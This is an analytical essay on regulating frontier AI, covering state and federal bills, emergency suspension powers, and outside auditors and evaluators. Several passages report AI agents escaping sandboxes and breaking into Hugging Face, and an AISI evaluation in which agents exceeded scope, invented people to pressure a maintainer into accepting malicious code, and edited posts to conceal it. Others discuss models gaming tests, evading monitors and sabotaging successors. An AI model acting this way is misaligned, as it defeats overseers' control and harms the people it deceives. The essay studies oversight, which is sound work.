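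California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said the law would formalise what many frontier developers already did. This is useful because the state can now fine a company for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. But the law doesn't require any company to promise to pause, and a month after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its own commitments to pause.

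New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a related law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, has a clause that would override state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill names all three state laws as targets of that clause.

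| Law | Status | Models or developers covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who can stop a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers began August 2026 | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | European Commission, within the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No emergency power | $1 million per violation |
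| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | No emergency power | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | US Commerce Secretary | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

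A short deadline helps only if it starts running early enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The term includes loss of control, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear when the reporting deadline starts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI might have had to report within three days of the first warning signs in late May, or it might have been allowed to wait about seven weeks longer, until it had traced the break-in to its own agents. It would be safer to start the three days whenever an agent gets out of its sandbox, even if nobody yet knows what it did. The regulator would receive many trivial reports, but it could ignore those.

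### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Once it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

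A company has to reach both figures to move up a level. A start-up that spent $12 billion trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would need neither a framework nor a verifier. Officials couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise its thresholds but not lower them. They couldn't lower the compute threshold either, even though better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

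Developers don't need a licence. Large ones must register with the government, but registering involves little more than naming their owners and contacts and paying a fee. The bill doesn't let officials refuse registration because a model is unsafe.

The verifiers do need a licence. Each must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will carry out its assessments. It can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that a company uses only internally. At least every six months, it must report to the government and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate a softer version first. If a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, it loses its licence unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The company still chooses its own verifier,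 which risks making the verifier lenient.

Under the bill, verifiers judge whether a developer's precautions are "acceptable", meaning that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a verifier values the benefits at $2 trillion and thinks the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble. The developer will also usually supply the estimate of the benefits.

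The verifiers would also arrive late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first verifier. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the department issued a licence as soon as the rules were due, developers wouldn't need a verifier until about September 2028. The first report could come six months later, and some experts expect superintelligence before then.

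The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect immediately. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. Both would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

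Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. That comes to $3.65 billion a year, which a developer might pay to stay ahead in a race for superintelligence. Executives are more likely to worry about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

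Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the evaluators could certify themselves under the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the evaluators or the department. It would also have to consider how an order could harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model running.

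*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but thought such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power, and said the draft left out some ideas Anthropic was still working on.

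Both bills would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but those state laws could no longer protect people if the federal rules were poor. The FRONTIER Act would keep some state protection by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue companies that break its reporting and verification rules. It would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stronger.

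That seems at odds with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, the company argued in its policy framework that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. It also wanted courts to read any override narrowly (Anthropic, 2026). Cimino has since said the company will rewrite this part of the draft.

Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But neither bill seems to let officials stop a model simply because it is speeding up AI development, even if it is building its own successors. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework had listed faster AI development as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety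 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the leaked draft allows the government to block a model only over the other three. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out faster AI development.

A Senate bill might settle some of these differences, but it has stalled. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl News, reports that Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to an agreement and attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models.

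### One dangerous model under both bills

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model that can take over the software that runs electricity grids, and its researchers already use the model in their work. An outside evaluator discovers that the model has copied itself to an unmonitored server. The evaluator thinks the model could cause a billion-dollar blackout within days. The company disagrees and still plans to release the model in two weeks.

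Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to report its discovery to the Commerce Secretary by Thursday, three days after making it. The Secretary could suspend the model that afternoon, without the usual warning to the company if there was no time for one. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The model would stay off during this process. If the company and the Secretary both used all their time, the decision would come 43 days after the discovery. The provisional order would expire five days later unless the Secretary had issued a final one.

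But the Secretary doesn't have to act. The Secretary might decline because the company is a major donor to the president's party, or because the Secretary believes its engineers. Neither the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would oversee the verifiers, nor any other federal official could issue an order instead, because the bill makes the Secretary's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

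Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours to report a danger, but according to Bot Mutiny, that period starts when the assessment is complete. An evaluator who found a danger three weeks before the assessment ended could apparently wait until after the release to report it.

If the evaluator reported it immediately, the department's lawyers would have to write their own case and take it to a federal judge in Washington. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day if they are convinced. But this judge would hear the company's engineers say that the copy was harmless, and would have no duty to give the government's experts more weight. The researchers could keep using the model during the case, and the public would have it too if the judge took more than two weeks.

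The FRONTIER Act is therefore much better at stopping this model, as long as the Secretary wants to stop it. Anthropic's draft would do better if the evaluator were wrong or the Secretary had invented the danger to punish the company.

### How the government stopped two models in June

Even without either bill, a government order has already led a developer to withdraw two frontier models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

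An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). LawAI, a legal think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and said Congress urgently needed to write a proper law. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government later worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

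The order worked quickly, but it was poorly suited to its purpose. Export controls mainly restrict who receives a technology, so the order sorted people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were. It also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models inside the company. An order like this would do little to stop a model trying to escape from its developer.

It is also hard to say whether the order was justified. LawAI wrote that the answer depended on whom one believed about the seriousness of the vulnerability that prompted the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively shut down major models without publicly explaining why.

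Ten days before that letter, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary review for new models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a model's national security risks before its release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that the director of the National Security Agency would lead decisions on which models qualified. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

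On 4 August, they showed a draft framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but the White House said it wouldn't publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology "baffling". Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, but that doesn't explain hiding which models qualify for review or what happens if one fails.

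The review also happens at the wrong time to catch some of the worst dangers. Forlini writes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. That same week, OpenAI's agents, some running on a version of GPT-5.6, were breaking out of an internal evaluation.

### The case for and against emergency powers

Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before the case for doing so is argued. He finds Anthropic's comparison with workplace safety unpersuasive because the harm from a factory accident is limited in a way that the harm from losing control of AI may not be. He adds that American law already lets a judge halt an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer.

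A rough calculation supports him. Let p be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, L the loss from that disaster, and C the cost of stopping a harmless model. Stopping it is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C/(C + L). If a 45-day suspension costs $500 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion, the government should act whenever p is above about 0.5%. If p is 1%, the government should issue the order even though 99 out of 100 such orders would stop a harmless model.

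Opponents of emergency powers can use the same figures. If nearly all justified orders stopped harmless models, an official who issues one out of spite will look much like a careful one. When the June executive order came out, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could "weaponize" its discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in court with the Pentagon. The directive against Anthropic's models came ten days later. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when a government gives no reasons.

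A suspension can do a company lasting damage even if a court later overturns it, because customers who lose a model for six weeks may move to a rival and stay there. The threat of suspension alone might persuade a company to drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the president.

The FRONTIER Act would guard against some of this. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days, state the conditions for lifting it, and show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported it. The ban on other federal restrictions would also make it harder to repeat what happened in June. But that ban covers only actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who wanted to hurt a company could cite some other national security concern.

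The bigger weakness is that no court could normally review a provisional order during the 45 days, and the Secretary could choose the person who conducts the hearing. The bill allows constitutional challenges to the emergency powers, but probably not a claim that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish one company for its opinions. It requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

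Most of this conflict disappears if longer stops require stronger evidence. An official could stop a model for, say, five days on thin evidence, and a judge would then have to approve any extension. Under American workplace law, temporary orders that a judge issues without notice also last at most five days. A company can survive five days offline, and an official with a real case should be able to show a judge some evidence by then. The judge would need technical advisers who worked for neither side, and the model should stay off while the judge decided.

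### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

An emergency power is useless if the people who hold it don't know about the danger. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen to a well-funded regulator with decades of experience.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Commercial flying had become very safe under this kind of arrangement, so it wasn't obviously foolish.

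The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

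Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

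The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft all along. For years it lacked information that Boeing had, and even after it had its own frightening estimate, it gave Boeing time. The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the public also worked for managers with a delivery schedule. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

An AI regulator that relied on developers' own safety tests would have the same problem and less experience. AI models also change after they are tested, much as MCAS did. A developer can add tools to a model or train it further, and a model that was harmless when tested may become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to report within seven days of determining that its earlier approval is no longer valid. That helps only if someone tells the verifier about the change or the verifier can detect it independently.

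### What a regulator needs, and how to test it

The first requirement is technical staff. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department many tasks, including writing rules, licensing verifiers and reading incident reports, but developers' fees would pay only for running the register. Congress would have to fund the rest every year. A US drug company pays more than $4 million for regulators to review a typical application for a new medicine. A similar fee for each frontier model would hardly affect a company that spends billions on training, and would pay for several good engineers.

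A good test of a regulator's engineers would be to give them several harmless models and one trained to have a hidden dangerous ability, and see whether they can pick out the dangerous one without the developer's help. This would be better evidence than qualifications and headcount, which don't prove that the engineers are good enough.

Access is harder to test, since regulators can't ask for a document they don't know exists. They could pick one of a company's internal evaluations at random, collect all its logs, and interview everyone who worked on it before managers could prepare them. Comparing the results with the company's own report would show how much it usually left out. If inspectors had done this at OpenAI in June, they might have found the agents' message board.

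Unannounced drills can measure a regulator's speed, but the law's deadlines matter too, and those in the FRONTIER Act look generous. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face within a week after the company opened a formal security incident. If a verifier had taken the full 72 hours to refer the danger, nearly half of that week would have passed before the Secretary heard about it.

Independence is the hardest to test. One way is to give officials the same technical file under different company names, some of companies owned by the president's allies and some by his critics. If the names change the decisions, the regulator isn't independent. Officials' real decisions are better evidence, if people can see the reasons for them. The Commerce Department could start by publishing the June letter to Anthropic and as much of the evidence behind it as security allows. Outsiders could then check whether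 other companies' models had the same weakness, and whether the government treated those companies the same way.

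## Outside auditors and evaluators placed inside companies

An AI developer usually knows far more about its models than any government agency does, just as Boeing's employees knew things about the 737 MAX that its regulator didn't. Outside auditors can narrow that gap, but an audit is only worth reading if the developer couldn't have arranged a favorable result. That depends largely on the terms on which the auditors work.

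### The terms of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent running on its computers, and wants an auditor to confirm this.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can consult several and publish only the most favorable result. If five firms each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving the monitoring, a developer that picks one at random gets a wrong approval 30% of the time. A developer that privately consults all five can publish a wrong approval 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Requiring developers to name their auditor before the work begins would remove most of that advantage.

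The developer usually pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, so upsetting Enron could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

The contract also limits what the auditor may see. To check the monitoring, the auditor needs a list of every place where agents run, and the developer writes that list. A careful auditor will compare it with records the developer had no reason to falsify, such as electricity bills.

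After an evaluation, somebody decides what to publish. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, did some of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the models' release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* therefore warns readers not to call this work an audit. The public can learn very little from a pass on those terms, because a failure would have stayed secret.

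Finally, a bad finding needs to have consequences. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would report to a government that could stop a model, but most evaluators today can only embarrass the company.

### What different kinds of access reveal

The simplest outside check is to test a finished model shortly before release. METR's *Updates* lists a summary, dated 26 June 2026, of such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, some of which ran on a version of GPT-5.6. A pre-release test of the model couldn't have revealed that OpenAI had run an internal evaluation without its best monitor.

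Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model used inside a company might sabotage its successor before any outsider tests it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.

Because models increasingly recognise tests, a pass is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though a failure is still informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and every safe model passes. A model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, that chance rises to about 5.8%. If all of them do, it is 10%, the same as before the test.

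Measuring what a model can do is also difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. AISI also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute, so an evaluator with a small budget may underestimate a model that a criminal or a foreign government would run for longer.

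Auditing a company's practices can find weaknesses that model tests miss. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies could then fix them, but three weeks is a short time, and engineers may change the systems the month after.

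Embedded evaluators stay longer and can follow such changes. The closest precedent is in banking, where federal examiners work year-round on the largest American banks, reading internal reports and questioning managers. The examiners keep most of their findings secret, but this matters less than it would at METR because they can order a bank to change. METR can't order a company to change, so a company that limits what METR can publish takes away most of its influence.

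Even examiners with legal powers don't always use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners who work inside a company for years may also start to sympathise with it, which is why inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants normally have to move on after seven years.

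### The experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence about auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half faced three changes:

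- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.

In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors knew what result their clients wanted.

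Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the plants with the highest emissions. The plants apparently expected the regulator to act on the more accurate reports it was now receiving, though it had not changed the limits or the penalties.

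Because the experiment mainly tested the changes as a package, it is unclear how much random assignment would have achieved alone. But the results show that the old auditors could measure pollution accurately, so more training would not have solved the problem.

### How much of this applies to AI

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and few organisations can evaluate them. Those organisations also specialise, so a group that studies biological weapons can't easily replace one that studies deceptive models. Random assignment would therefore be less flexible than it was in Gujarat. But even choosing randomly between two qualified evaluators would help, because the developer couldn't reward a lenient one with next year's contract.

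A central payment system would be easier to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a public fund, which would pay evaluators regardless of their findings. METR has achieved something similar by relying on donations. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. However, it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models.

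METR still needs companies to give it access. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may soften its criticism so that a developer will invite it back. A legal right of access would make such an evaluator less dependent on the developer, as the central fund made Gujarat's auditors less dependent on the companies they audited.

Repeat checks would work well for some findings. A second team can rerun a test on the same model or examine the same logs. If an auditor gets one finding in ten wrong, re-checking 20 random findings has an 88% chance of exposing at least one mistake. Repeat checks are much less useful for deciding whether a model is hiding its intentions, since two honest teams could agree and both be wrong.

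Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a factory, both of which AI regulation mostly lacks. More truthful reports about AI might change little if nobody penalises companies with bad results.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access | Who receives the findings | Possible result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
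| Gujarat before the experiment | The factory | The factory | The law requires visits | The regulator | Penalties or closure |
| Gujarat's new system | A random draw | A central fund | The law requires visits | The regulator | Penalties or closure |
| American bank examiners | The government | Banks, mainly through compulsory fees | The law | The regulator and the bank | Legal orders |
| METR at Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | The public, after redactions | Bad publicity |

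### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. Publishing that criticism should make METR's favourable findings more believable.

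In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

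According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The numerical difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on how much AI is speeding up its work. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

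METR based this on a much larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff interviewed Anthropic's employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

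Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though they didn't all agree on the overall estimate. Chan and Huamani report that they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

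Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. But Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

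Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one, since a report meant to warn about rapid progress shouldn't teach rivals how to achieve it. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would give the same reason. A version of Gujarat's repeat checks could help, in which a second evaluator reads the same evidence in confidence, forms its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publishes only the number. Agreement between the two estimates would show that the result didn't depend on one team's judgement, though both could still be wrong.

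METR was able to publish findings that contradicted Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which is better evidence of METR's independence than a favourable report would have been. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. METR's reports may have influenced the decision, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

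### What the companies have agreed to since September

METR's team at Anthropic now has six members. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, but Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

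Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses. The partnership may be a small part of Accenture's income, but outsiders would need to know how much it brings in to judge whether Accenture meets Anthropic's standard of financial independence.

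On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says all four are good choices but that the arrangements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use, and that its monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

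Apollo has also accepted a more unusual restriction. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This protects the company from gossip, but an evaluator might first have heard about much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face incident in casual conversation with employees. In late May, an evaluator who heard that agents were using an improvised message board would have had to find it in the logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it, before telling the public.

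METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But an assessment limited to one training run could easily miss trouble in a separate evaluation, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers understand what is happening inside their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests its founders value their independence. But an evaluator's staff might be gentler with a company that could make them rich, so developers should agree not to buy their evaluators for several years after an assessment.

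### An inspector that caused an incident

Evaluators can also create danger. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To find out what a skilled attacker could do with the models, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

In 10 of those runs, agents targeted real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world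 harm.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, far faster than OpenAI, which took weeks to respond to its own warning signs. But the agents had already been active for three days, with no monitoring of the evaluation as it ran.

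AISI was candid about the causes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had published its finding about cheating in cyber evaluations only four days before the trouble started. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against them, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

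In some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough. AISI has since been tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Evaluators must now justify giving a model internet access, which they previously allowed by default.

AISI had good reasons to disable the filters, since testers who leave every protection on learn little about what happens when a thief removes them. But evaluators will therefore often run dangerous models in riskier conditions than customers do. Evaluators need containment at least as strong as the developers', and someone to check it. California's and New York's incident-reporting duties apply to developers, so an outside laboratory that caused the next incident might not have to report it under those laws.

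AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently. But METR lists AISI among its funders, so AISI would be funding its own reviewer. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts of interest it can't avoid, and a few more are likely in a field this small. For example, its staff page lists Greenblatt, who, as Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate OpenAI.

Evaluators are also targets for theft, because they may hold confidential information from several developers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Giving more evaluators access would make it easier to check their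 work, but each one would be another possible source of leaks.

### Standards for the auditors

People often describe a company as "audited" without saying whether someone spent an afternoon reading its documents or a year inside its offices. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make that difference clear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI assurance levels" that describe how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

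Current practice is far from that highest level. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR said that its methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game them. An auditor who had to assume dishonesty would need to copy logs directly from the company's servers, choose which employees to interview, and sometimes arrive without warning. No developer has publicly agreed to all of this.

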